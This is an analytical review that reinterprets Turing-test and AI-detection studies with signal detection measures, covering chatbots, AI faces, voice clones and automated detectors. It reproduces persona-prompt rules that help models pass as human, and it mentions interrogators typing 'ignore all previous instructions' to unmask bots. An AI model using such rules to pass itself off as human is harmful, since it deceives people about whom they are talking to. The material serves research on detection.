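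Jones and Bergen criticised the game because two minutes left little time for difficult questions, and because players had to convince their partners that they were human while also questioning them. They also wrote that the task had no baseline. The games between two people provide a human baseline, but the game had no deliberately weak program like ELIZA to show whether players were paying attention. When Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 one of the game's published prompts in their own five-minute test, GPT-4 passed in only 21% of 43 games.

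Some players pretended to be bots for fun, which might have lowered the human baseline. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, however, when players used phrases typical of AI, their partners still recognised them as human 75% of the time, slightly more often than average. Players who copied replies from earlier conversations with bots seem to have been more convincing as bots.

Jannai and colleagues also report players' accuracy in particular kinds of conversation. Converting their figures separates the players who were better at the task from those who were just more trusting.

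| Conversations | People called human | Bots called human | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | 40% | 0.87 | −0.18 |
| Player was overly polite | 80.9% | 47.8% | 0.93 | −0.41 |
| Player discussed social media trends | 79.7% | 44.6% | 0.97 | −0.35 |
| Player was rude or vulgar | 76.2% | 36.4% | 1.06 | −0.18 |
| Player asked for things AI usually refuses to do | 74.8% | 35.1% | 1.05 | −0.14 |

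Polite players recognised people more often than rude players did, but only because they were more inclined to answer "human" about everyone. Rude players and players who made forbidden requests had higher sensitivity, meaning they were better at telling people from AIs. Their methods may have drawn out more useful evidence, or better players may have preferred those methods.

Players judged rude people to be human 86.7% of the time and vulgar bots to be human 47.9% of the time. Both rates are well above average, which is consistent with rudeness making people and bots seem more human.

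### Undisclosed teammates and "not sure" answers

Interrogators in these games knew they might be talking to a machine. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, studied people who had not been told this. They put 786 people into online groups of three for a ten-minute text discussion about a survival exercise, a self-driving car dilemma or a film plot. Some groups contained one or two AI agents with ordinary names, but the participants believed all their teammates were people. The researchers asked them only afterwards whether each teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as a third option.

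| Teammate | Answered "human" | Answered "AI" | Answered "not sure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 245 | 147 | 887 |
| An AI agent | 358 | 217 | 110 | 685 |

Yan and colleagues report a d' of 0.117 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257) and conclude that participants did not distinguish AI from human teammates better than chance. They state that they did not force "not sure" answers into either category, but they divided the number of "AI" answers by all judgments, including the unsure ones. This has the same effect as counting "not sure" as "human". The next table compares that choice with two alternatives.

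| Treatment of "not sure" | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as "human" | 72% | 68% | 0.12 | −0.54 |
| Left out | 67% | 62% | 0.12 | −0.37 |
| Counted as "AI" | 56% | 52% | 0.09 | −0.10 |

Sensitivity hardly changes because participants were unsure about people and AI agents at similar rates (17% and 16% of judgments). The apparent bias, however, drops from a strong leaning towards "human" to almost none. Treating "not sure" as the middle point on a three-point confidence scale gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.52, barely above chance.

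The best way to count "not sure" answers depends on the purpose of the study. Someone who is unsure about a stranger online will often keep talking as if to a person, so counting "not sure" as "human" would be reasonable in a study of fraud. If unsure people instead checked the stranger's identity, "not sure" would be closer to "AI".

Yan and colleagues describe the bias as slight because β was 1.065. They treat the AI as the target, so a value above 1 means a bias towards answering "human". But when sensitivity is this low, β stays close to 1 even if the bias is strong, so the c of −0.54 describes the participants' bias better.

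The participants showed some sensitivity to the difference. On a seven-point scale of humanness, they rated people 5.40 on average and AI agents 5.10, a statistically significant gap of about 0.18 standard deviations. This is consistent with a true d' that is small but above zero, and the confidence interval also includes such values.

Yan and colleagues then calculated a separate d' for each participant, to find out whether the average concealed a few skilled detectors. The scores had a mean of −0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.70, and the researchers concluded that everyone was uniformly poor at the task. Each participant had judged only two teammates, however. In groups with one AI agent, this meant one person and one AI. After the correction for perfect scores, only three results were possible:

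- 1.35 for a participant who was right about both teammates;
- 0 for one who gave both the same answer;
- −1.35 for one who was wrong about both.

Someone who answered perfectly would score 1.35, but so would one in four people who tossed a coin for each answer. The scores clustered around zero largely because many participants gave both teammates the same answer. The researchers found no relationship between individual scores and personality or knowledge of AI, but with scores this unreliable, they were unlikely to detect one.

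The 95% confidence interval for the group average has an upper limit of 0.062, so if everyone else was guessing, at most about 5% of the participants could have been flawless detectors. The share could be higher if other participants consistently got the labels the wrong way round.

### AI faces that look more human than real ones

Judges can also assess recorded material, which they cannot question. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) showed people transcripts of Turing tests that others had conducted. The readers' accuracy was below chance overall, and they judged the best GPT-4 witness human more often than they did real people.

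Researchers call this pattern hyperrealism, a term that comes from work on faces. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, first reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Nightingale and Farid, whose participants had called 69.5% of White AI faces human but only 52.2% of photographs of White people. For faces of other races the rates were almost equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%. Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 new participants, all White Americans, who each judged 50 AI faces and 50 real ones, one at a time.

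The new participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the real faces to be human. Their average d' was −0.49, which means they tended to call AI faces human more often than real ones. Participants who were fooled by more AI faces tended to be more confident in their judgments of AI faces.

StyleGAN2, the program that made the faces, was trained on faces that were about 69% White, and such programs tend to reproduce the most common features of their training data. Miller and colleagues proposed that White AI faces are therefore closer to an average face than most real faces are, and that people find them familiar and take them for human.

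This cannot be the whole explanation. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, used ChatGPT to make a fictional counterpart for each of 96 real photographs. Only a quarter of the faces were White, with the rest split equally between Black, East Asian and South Asian people, yet the average d' was −0.50, almost the same as in Miller and colleagues' experiment. Participants took about 80% of the AI images for real photographs, compared with about 60% of the real ones. In the notation used here, c was −0.51. Kramer and colleagues report it as +0.51 because they use positive values for a leaning towards "real photo".

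Each participant made 96 judgments, so individual scores were much more informative than in the group-chat study. Their standard deviation was about 0.98, compared with about 0.3 from chance alone. Some participants could therefore sort the images well, and others sorted them well but reversed the labels.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested people with an exceptional ability to remember and match faces. These super-recognisers identified 41% of AI faces as "not real", compared with 30% and 31% in two control groups. Their pass rate for AI faces was thus 59%, about ten points lower than that of the controls. Greater suspicion could have produced that gap, so Gray and colleagues also ran a version with an AI face and a real face side by side. The super-recognisers did better there too, which points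 to higher sensitivity. (Gray and colleagues call both tasks "forced-choice", but only the second is a forced-choice design in the sense used here.)

About five minutes of training on visible faults, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, helped both groups by a similar amount. If the super-recognisers had already been looking for such faults, they should have gained less. Gray and colleagues conclude that the super-recognisers were using other clues.

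### The same voices in different company

Hyperrealism depends as much on the score of real items as on the score of AI items, and the score of real items can change within days. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared 40 recordings of people reading a sentence aloud with two kinds of AI voice from ElevenLabs. Generic voices matched the speakers only in accent, sex and rough age, while clones imitated each speaker using about four minutes of recorded speech. Each of the three experiments had 50 listeners.

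| AI voices in the experiment | People called human | Generic voices called human | Clones called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic voices only | 81% | 41% | – |
| Clones only | 62% | – | 58% |
| Both kinds | 72% | 39% | 70% |

The human recordings were identical in all three experiments, but their score ranged from 62% to 81%. Lavan and colleagues suggest that people sound more real next to unconvincing AI voices, and that listeners doubt their own judgment when the AI voices are very good. In every experiment, listeners called about 60% of all the recordings human, so they may have set their cut-off based on the range of voices they heard.

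The clones' pass rate rose from 58% to 70% when the generic voices joined them because listeners became more inclined to judge both clones and people human, with c falling from −0.29 to −0.65. They did not become worse at recognising clones, for which the average d' was 0.10 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second. Only the second value was significantly above zero, but the two are too close for this to mean much. Listeners could barely distinguish clones from people in either experiment, and there was no overall hyperrealism.

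For generic voices, Lavan and colleagues report a d' of 1.30 in the first experiment and 2.93 in the third. The 2.93 figure does not fit the percentages, since rates of 72% and 39% give a d' of about 0.86. Averaging individual scores can give a somewhat higher d' than pooling the answers, but not one more than three times as high.

Human baselines for photographs also vary between experiments. Kramer and colleagues took their real photographs from Nightingale and Farid's collection. Their participants judged these photographs to be real 58% of the time, compared with 51% for Nightingale and Farid's participants. A human baseline from another experiment is therefore unreliable even when the human items are the same.

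### Choosing the items

Researchers rarely use everything an AI system produces. Miller and colleagues used AI faces that had been screened for obvious faults, such as extra faces in the background. They argue that this is realistic, because people who use AI faces also discard the bad ones. But they point out that Tucciarelli and colleagues had earlier used faces chosen for being especially realistic, which made a finding of hyperrealism more likely.

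Suppose that judges would call 50 of 100 AI faces and 50 of 100 real faces human. If researchers first discard the 20 least convincing AI faces, all of which judges would have called AI, then judges will call 50 of the remaining 80 human, or 62.5%. The real faces still score 50%, so d' is −0.32, and the AI appears hyperrealistic only because of the screening.

Selecting human items can have the same result. If the researchers discard the 20 most convincing real faces instead, judges call 30 of the remaining 80 human, or 37.5%. The AI faces score 50%, and d' is again −0.32. If they do both, d' is −0.64. Ordinary exclusion rules can unintentionally remove some of the most convincing photographs. Gray and colleagues excluded pictures with hats, glasses, hands over the face or other people in view. If AI systems have trouble with such details, seeing them in a real photograph may be good evidence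 that it is genuine.

Screening probably does not account for all of Miller and colleagues' result. The non-White AI faces in Nightingale and Farid's experiment were not hyperrealistic, and there is no obvious reason for screening to have helped only the White faces.

The quality of the human items also matters. In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier (2026) used poor webcam photographs as the real faces and asked ChatGPT to imitate their style. Participants saw the faces in pairs, and most took the AI faces for the real ones. They did so more often when the same faces were matched on race and gender within each pair, which made the AI face's more polished appearance stand out. Participants may have expected a real photograph to be better than a bad webcam picture, so this result should not be generalised to good photographs.

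Lavan and colleagues tried to treat the AI and human recordings equally. They regenerated AI recordings that had audible faults, avoided human recordings with reading mistakes, and removed breaths and background noise from every recording. This prevents listeners from recognising the AI by its faults, but it may also remove signs that a speaker is human. The d' of about 0.1 for clones therefore applies to clean recordings of single sentences. Listeners might be better at telling a clone from a person who breathes, hesitates and has to respond to what the listener says.

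In conversation studies, choosing a prompt is also a form of selection. Jones and Bergen wrote dozens of prompts for their public game, and GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% with one prompt to 49.7% with the best. With the second-best prompt, which scored 39%, d' would have been 0.69 instead of 0.42. In 2024 they used an adapted version of the best prompt but accepted whoever signed up as human witnesses. In the public game, some human witnesses pretended to be machines.

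This comparison is suitable for estimating how well a determined deceiver could do, since a deceiver would also look for the best prompt. It is less suitable for judging whether GPT-4 is generally as convincing as the typical person. That would require either testing typical prompts against typical people or selecting the most convincing people as carefully as the prompt.

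## Choosing between a human and a machine

When interrogators must pick one of two witnesses as the human, a general tendency to answer "human" can't raise the machine's score. Jones and Bergen used this three-party design in three experiments, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. The first involved 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego, and the second 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators messaged both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason.

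OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played in two versions. One version received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with the rules, details of the chat interface and recent news. The other also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona served as weaker opponents. The table gives the win rates over 1,023 games, and its last column converts the combined rate to d' with the forced-choice formula.

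| AI witness | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Combined | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 1.14 |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without one, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o did not significantly outperform ELIZA in either population.

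The undergraduates were better than the Prolific participants at recognising every AI witness. They could ask about campus slang or lunch spots, which may have helped. But shared local knowledge is probably not the whole reason, because they also did better with all but one of the questioning strategies the researchers compared.

### Three times as long to decide

The third experiment tested whether five minutes had been too short. 205 Prolific participants played 396 games of fifteen minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers gave the persona to GPT-5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games (a d' of −0.32), LLaMa won 56% (−0.21) and ELIZA won 17% (1.35).

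Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. LLaMa's earlier overall rate was also 56%, but that figure included undergraduates. Each drop could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.1 for both), and the later participants may have had more experience of AI, but both drops are in the direction we would expect if extra time helped. LLaMa's d' moved from −0.53 to −0.21, so the interrogators went from being wrong more often than not to being nearly random.

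Longer conversations do not always help judges tell humans from machines. In a Finnish-language test, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges gave repeated verdicts during 36 games. Of all 178 verdicts, 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. By the end, judges were undecided less often, but when they did decide, they were hardly more accurate.

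### Good discrimination with the labels reversed

If interrogators had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from people, they would have picked it as the human in about half of its 254 games. They picked it in 185, and guessing would produce a result that extreme less than one time in a billion. The interrogators were therefore responding to some difference between GPT-4.5's conversation and that of the human witnesses, but they took it as a sign of being human, so reversing all their verdicts would have given the right answer in 73% of games.

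GPT-4.5's d' of −0.87 is almost as far from zero as ELIZA's 1.04, so interrogators distinguished GPT-4.5 from people nearly as well as they did ELIZA. LLaMa won fewer games than GPT-4.5 but was much harder to distinguish from a person.

The researchers did not tell participants after each round whether they had been right, so an interrogator with a mistaken idea of how machines write had no chance to correct it. With feedback, interrogators might learn that the witness who seems more human is usually the machine, and GPT-4.5's win rate could then fall well below 50%.

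Interrogators most often explained their choices by citing linguistic style, such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation. Only 12% of games included the kind of knowledge or reasoning question Turing had imagined. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or how badly the witness fits their idea of an AI.

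### Is a 50% winner indistinguishable?

Whether GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test depends on the standard. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, argues that a machine passes if interrogators call it human at least as often as they call the human witness human. In a three-party game, this means at least 50% of the time. The standard has no upper limit, so Giunti counts GPT-4.5's result, if confirmed, as the first experimental demonstration of a pass.

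Indistinguishability is a different standard, because a machine can fail it by winning too often as well as too rarely. Giunti also proposes dividing a machine's win rate by 50% to measure how close the machine comes to human performance. Turing's forecast of 30% would score 0.6, and GPT-4.5 would score 1.46. A score of 1.46 makes sense as a measure of success in the game, but not of similarity to people.

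Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a win rate significantly above 50% could count as a failure of indistinguishability. Some participants can also be distinguishing the machine from the human when the overall win rate is 50%. Undergraduates picked LLaMa as the human in 45% of games, and Prolific participants did so in 65%. A sample with three undergraduates for every Prolific participant would have produced a win rate of about 50%, even though the Prolific participants picked LLaMa much more often than chance.

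Individual interrogators may have differed in the same way, with some usually right and others usually wrong. The five-minute experiments can't show this for any one machine, because each interrogator met each persona model only once. The researchers found no personal characteristic, such as age or knowledge of language models, that predicted accuracy in both populations, but interrogators may still have differed in skill in ways the survey did not measure.

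Other judges can also find evidence in the conversations that the interrogators missed. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, picked the human in 89% of pairs, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.8. It stayed accurate against the persona models, although the human interrogators had been right in only 40% of those games.

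GPTZero's results also show how much a comparison can help a judge. The researchers had GPTZero score the two conversations separately and picked the one with the higher "human" score, as the difference model describes. This method was 89% accurate, but GPTZero was only 77% accurate when it had to label conversations one at a time. An unbiased judge with a d' of 1.8 should label about 81% correctly, so most of the 12-point gap comes from the change of task.

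Different questions might also have helped the human interrogators. In the five-minute games, interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either approach, and those who did may have been more skilled anyway.

### Where would GPT-4.5 rank among people?

Jones and Bergen argue that GPT-4.5's 73% win rate does not necessarily make it distinguishable from people, because real people also differ in how human they seem. If two people played against each other, one might win most of the games because of personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human. GPT-4.5 may similarly fall within the human range, towards the top.

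Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, compares the three-party test to a television cooking competition. The judges rate each dish against the others and by their own tastes, so a losing chef is not necessarily a bad one. Likewise, a person who loses to GPT-4.5 may be convincing against a different opponent.

The strength of the reply depends on how much people differ. Suppose that each witness has a usual level of human-likeness, and that random noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects the impression each witness makes in a given game. The usual levels of human witnesses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s, while the machine's usual level is always D above the human average. The machine's lead over a randomly chosen person then has a mean of D and a variance of 2 + s², because the noise affects both witnesses. The machine's win rate is therefore

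win rate = Φ(D/√(2 + s²)).

For a win rate of 73%, D must be 0.61 × √(2 + s²). If s is 0.5, D is 0.92, which puts the machine 1.84 standard deviations above the average person, near the top 3% of people. If s is 1, D is 1.06, and the machine is near the top 14%. The table gives results for other values of s. For comparison, its last column shows how often the more convincing of two randomly chosen people would beat the other.

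| Spread of human witnesses (s) | People more convincing than GPT-4.5 | People more convincing than LLaMa | Games won by the more convincing of two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02% | 19% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 33% | 65% |
| 1 | 14% | 40% | 75% |
| 2 | 23% | 43% | 85% |

The reply works well for LLaMa, which would be a fairly ordinary witness in every row. For GPT-4.5, it works only if people differ substantially in how convincing they are. If s is 1, GPT-4.5 does about as well as the better of two people. If s is 0.25, hardly anyone is as convincing as GPT-4.5, and interrogators could reasonably suspect a witness that convincing.

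Even if GPT-4.5 falls within the human range, it differs from a human witness because the same persona can appear in thousands of conversations. Someone who talked to it repeatedly might learn to recognise it, as we can learn to recognise a particular person's writing. The machine could then seem as human as a very convincing person and still be easy to pick out.

### Data that would settle the question

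To estimate s, researchers need repeated judgments of the same people. The five-minute experiments provide some, because each participant was the human witness in four games. If people differ greatly, more witnesses will have won nearly all or almost none of their games than luck alone would produce. A multilevel model could estimate s from these results while allowing for the strength of each AI opponent and the skill of each interrogator. Jones and Bergen have published the necessary data.

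In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones asked 50 students to read 616 transcripts from a two-party test, 221 of them with human witnesses. About four students judged each transcript, and they judged the human witnesses to be human 73% of the time. If the human transcripts did not differ in human-likeness, two readers of the same one would agree 61% of the time by chance. On the assumptions used above, they would agree about 65% of the time if s were 0.5 and about 73% of the time if s were 1.

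Rathi and colleagues report moderate agreement between readers, with a kappa of 0.54 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That figure covers human and AI transcripts together, so it partly reflects the obvious difference between ELIZA and the most convincing AI witness. Agreement on the human transcripts alone would be more useful, though it would still mix differences between people with differences between conversations. The best design would record each person in several conversations and have several judges assess each conversation.

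### A prepared machine against unprepared people

The human witnesses received no help comparable to the persona prompt. Hager and colleagues reproduce the prompt, which describes a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who likes video games and doesn't try very hard to seem human. It instructs the model never to end a sentence with a full stop, to leave out apostrophes, to keep most replies under five words, to use slang such as "ngl" (not gonna lie) occasionally, and to avoid displaying wide knowledge.

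Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and the two models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, or up to 35 combinations. They tested their choices on new games, so luck in the exploratory study did not inflate the 73%. But, as in their earlier tests, they did not select the human witnesses in the same way. The most convincing of 35 people would typically be near the top 3%, which is where GPT-4.5 would rank if s were 0.5.

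The same model can score above or below the human baseline depending on its prompt. In the transcripts used by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o passed 84% of the time with an informal prompt that asked for spelling mistakes, 64% with a sarcastic one and 30% with minimal instructions. Against the human rate of 73%, these figures correspond to d' values of −0.38, 0.25 and 1.14. Claims about whether GPT-4o is as convincing as a person therefore mean little unless they specify the prompt.

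Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt does not undermine the result, since every AI system requires some kind of instruction and a model without any would simply say it was an AI. This is a good defence of the claim that the prompted system can pass, but the prompt matters more if the question is what the model can do by itself. The researchers used the prompt to explain how to appear human. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's news release about the experiments, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that requires.

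They also argue that superficial tricks could not be enough, because the machine has to seem more human than half of its human opponents. This argument is less persuasive, because a machine can win most of its games by exaggerating a habit that interrogators associate with people, such as leaving out punctuation.

The researchers acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. The Prolific participants were 39 on average, so many presumably wrote quite differently from the persona. An easy test would be to give the human witnesses the same description and style rules. If GPT-4.5's win rate then fell to about 50%, its advantage would have come mainly from the style.

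### When the human has to lie too

The comparison favours people in one respect, because only the machine has to invent a life and keep the details consistent. In the news release, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". The persona may partly offset the machine's disadvantage, since a witness who gives short, unenthusiastic answers has fewer details to invent.

A fairer test of deception would compare the machine with a person who also has to lie. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison by asking interrogators to recognise a particular person. In groups of three people who knew each other well, the interrogator chatted with one friend and with another who was pretending to be the first. They discussed a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the interrogator could not just ask about shared memories.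 The human impostors won 13 of 30 rounds (43%) and earned $10 for each win.

The researchers then built an AI impostor of the paper's lead author, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and an archive of 434,085 messages from his personal conversations. The author's friends and colleagues picked the AI over the real author in 7 of 20 rounds (35%). This is slightly below the human impostors' 43%, but with so few rounds the difference could easily be due to chance. In another ten rounds, the AI competed against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and the AI won seven.

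Seven wins out of ten is also consistent with guessing, as Wellyanto and colleagues point out. But both witnesses have to imitate the same person, so their tasks are much more alike than in an ordinary three-party test, although the AI could search ten years of messages while the friends had to rely on memory.

### The man-and-woman game as a benchmark

Turing's original game also provides a human impostor as a baseline. Temtsin and colleagues ran it at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, alongside a game in which GPT-4-Turbo competed with a person. They analysed 37 games of each kind and gave the interrogators no time limit.

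The man fooled interrogators in 21 of the 37 man-and-woman games, or 57%. GPT-4-Turbo fooled them in only one of its games, or 3%, which fell far short of Turing's standard. The interrogators' 97% accuracy against GPT-4-Turbo gives a d' of about 2.7. This estimate is imprecise because they made only one error, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, about 1.5, is well above ELIZA's 1.04 in the five-minute experiments.

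The benchmark is much less certain because it rests on 37 games, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 73% for the man's success rate. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant difference from 50% and suggest that researchers could use 50% as a cheaper substitute. But their data are too sparse to show that the man's rate is close to 50%. If men fooled interrogators 70% of the time, LLaMa's 56% would beat the substitute but fall well short of Turing's standard.

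GPT-4.5's 73% is higher than the men's 57%, but this does not show that GPT-4.5 met Turing's standard, because the interrogators, time limits and human witnesses differed. The man-and-woman benchmark also depends on how much typed conversation reveals about gender, which may vary between populations. Applying this benchmark to GPT-4.5 would require running both games with the same kind of participants.

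### Why the two experiments disagree

The prompts were almost opposites. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, in up to two sentences, but to make frequent grammatical errors and omit needless punctuation. Formal language is a poor way to pass as human, since readers in *Judging the Judges* often gave excessive formality and perfect grammar as reasons for an "AI" verdict. The prompt also asked the model to wait before replying, which a language model can't do by itself. If the chat software did not add a delay, the fast replies could have revealed that the model was a machine.

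Results with other prompts suggest that the prompt matters a great deal. GPT-4 with an informal persona had a predicted win rate of about 41% in the 2024 two-party test, far above GPT-4-Turbo's 3%. In the 2026 experiments, GPT-4o without a persona won only 17% of its games against undergraduates. The persona and the choice of model could therefore account for most of the gap between GPT-4.5's 73% and GPT-4-Turbo's 3%. Chance could explain part of the smaller gap between GPT-4o's 17%, from 54 games, and GPT-4-Turbo's 3%, from 37.

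Temtsin and colleagues put more weight on time. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to identify the machine and 24 minutes to decide between the man and the woman. Only 4 of the 74 games ended within five minutes, which suggests that a five-minute limit stops many interrogators before they are ready. For studies that use the 50% benchmark, Temtsin and colleagues recommend a limit of 14 to 23 minutes. The fifteen-minute games fall within that range, yet GPT-5 and LLaMa still won more than half of them. Too little time can't be the main reason for the disagreement, although a longer limit might reduce the machines' win rates somewhat.

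Temtsin and colleagues also found that the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. This is weak evidence about the effect of a time limit, because the interrogators chose when to stop. They could stop early when the answer seemed obvious, so the longer games may have been the harder ones.

The interrogators may also have differed. Those in New Zealand sat in a supervised room with a separate laptop for each witness, and they practised until they felt comfortable with the procedure. Many Prolific participants were presumably at home, playing several games for a fixed payment. The New Zealand interrogators may have been more attentive, though they were not AI specialists, since the researchers excluded computer science and philosophy students from the machine game. Testing one model with both prompts, the same interrogators and the same time limit would show how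 much of the disagreement comes from the prompts and how much from the interrogators.

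## Whether the difference is absent or the judge misses it

In the Finnish-language test, the judges' final verdicts were wrong almost as often as they were right. The machine passed by a criterion the researchers had registered in advance, but *Cultural Competence in Context* points out that such a score cannot show whether the machine imitated humans well or the judges were poor at the task. The same is true of any d' near zero, because d' depends on both the judge and the set of items.

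In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separate the two explanations using two terms from neuroscience. Encoding is the information about the source that a text contains, and readout is the judge's use of that information. If people and an AI system produce the same texts equally often, the texts contain no information about their source, and every judge will perform at chance (50%). If the texts differ, a judge may still perform at chance by ignoring the difference, or below chance by misinterpreting it.

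Suppose 10% of people's answers and 60% of an AI system's answers contain a semicolon, and the answers are otherwise alike. A judge who ignores punctuation will be guessing. If the judge instead answers "human" whenever there is no semicolon, they will call 90% of people's answers and 40% of the AI's answers human, and will be right 75% of the time.

### The best possible judge

Any rule for judging single texts divides them into those to call human and those to call AI. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate that any such rule could achieve:

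TV = max(H − F).

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In the semicolon example it is 0.5, because no other rule gives a larger difference than 90% minus 40%.

With equal numbers of human and AI texts, accuracy is ½ + (H − F)/2, so the best possible judge has an accuracy of ½ + TV/2. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) uses Le Cam's lemma to give the same limit in terms of errors. The two error rates must add up to at least 1 − TV.

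In a forced choice, the best possible judge can do better, up to a limit of

accuracy = ½ + TV − TV²/2.

*Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) credits this formula to Sadasivan and colleagues, who derived it for the area under the ROC curve. The formula describes the most favourable case, in which a share TV of human texts are unmistakably human, the same share of AI texts are unmistakably AI, and the rest are indistinguishable. The judge is right whenever at least one of the two texts is unmistakable. The probability that neither is unmistakable is (1 − TV)², and the judge must then guess, so the accuracy is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the same formula rearranged. With a TV of 0.5, the limit is 87.5%. The semicolon judge would stay at 75% in a forced choice, because the two answers often both have a semicolon or both lack one.

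The formula also works in reverse. If some judge achieves a given forced-choice accuracy, then

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 − 2 × accuracy).

If even one judge can reliably tell AI output from human output, a difference exists, but a judge's failure to do so is only weak evidence that there is none. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) describes a classifier trained to separate people's social media replies from AI-written ones, and treats accuracy near 50% as a sign of successful mimicry. Such a score would show only that this classifier could not tell them apart.

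The distance also depends on how much text the judge sees. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) considers a feature that is slightly more common in one source than in the other, by a margin δ. A judge who has n independent texts from one source can count how many have the feature, and the probability of each kind of error is then at most exp(−nδ²/2). If δ is 0.1 and the texts differ only in this feature, the best judge of a single text is right 55% of the time. With 1,000 texts from the same source, counting the feature gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. A judge with a year of posts could therefore easily recognise an AI system that is nearly impossible to identify from one message.

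### People and GPT models judge the same answers

Zhao and colleagues used the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short scene involving deception, irony or misunderstanding and explain in their own words what a character is thinking or doing. They took answers to eight stories from people and GPT-4, keeping only those that earned full marks so that judges could not recognise a source by its mistakes. They then paired each AI answer with a human answer to the same story, which gave 119 pairs. A second series, with new human answers and answers from GPT-5, gave 120 pairs. They did not tell the models to write like a person.

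Each judge read one story and one pair of answers, chose between them and explained the choice. Half of the judges had to find the human answer and the other half the AI answer, and each pair appeared in both orders. Four people judged each combination, so the two series needed 3,824 people. Because each person made only one judgment, judges could not form expectations over many trials, but the data also cannot show whether some people were consistently good. GPT-4 and GPT-5 judged the pairs that contained their own answers, under the same scheme.

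The published d' values need conversion before they can be compared with those from single-stimulus studies. Zhao and colleagues calculated d' as z(H) − z(F), treating "first" as the positive answer, without the division by √2 that the forced-choice formula requires. This makes their values 1.41 times too large. But they also calculated d' separately for each pair, from four judgments in each order, with a correction for perfect scores. Even a perfect record then gives a d' of only 2.56, so high scores in particular come out too low. The last column of the table shows the range of accuracy compatible with each value, if the published figures are averages over pairs.

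| Judge | Task | Reported d' | Divided by √2 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on GPT-4's answers | Find the AI | 1.36 | 0.96 | 75–80% |
| People, on GPT-4's answers | Find the human | 1.10 | 0.78 | 70–76% |
| GPT-4, on its own answers | Find the AI | 0.79 | 0.56 | 63–70% |
| GPT-4, on its own answers | Find the human | −1.11 | −0.78 | 24–30% |
| People, on GPT-5's answers | Find the AI | 0.77 | 0.54 | 63–69% |
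| People, on GPT-5's answers | Find the human | 0.27 | 0.19 | 52–59% |
| GPT-5, on its own answers | Find the AI | 2.09 | 1.48 | 90–92% |
| GPT-5, on its own answers | Find the human | 2.01 | 1.42 | 89–91% |

People found GPT-5 harder to recognise than GPT-4, while GPT-5 was a far better judge than GPT-4 or people.

People did better when asked to find the AI answer than when asked to find the human one, especially in the GPT-5 series, even though identifying one also identifies the other. They may have a clearer idea of how AI systems write than of how people write, though the experiment did not test this. The three-party imitation game asks interrogators to pick the human, which was the harder instruction in this experiment.

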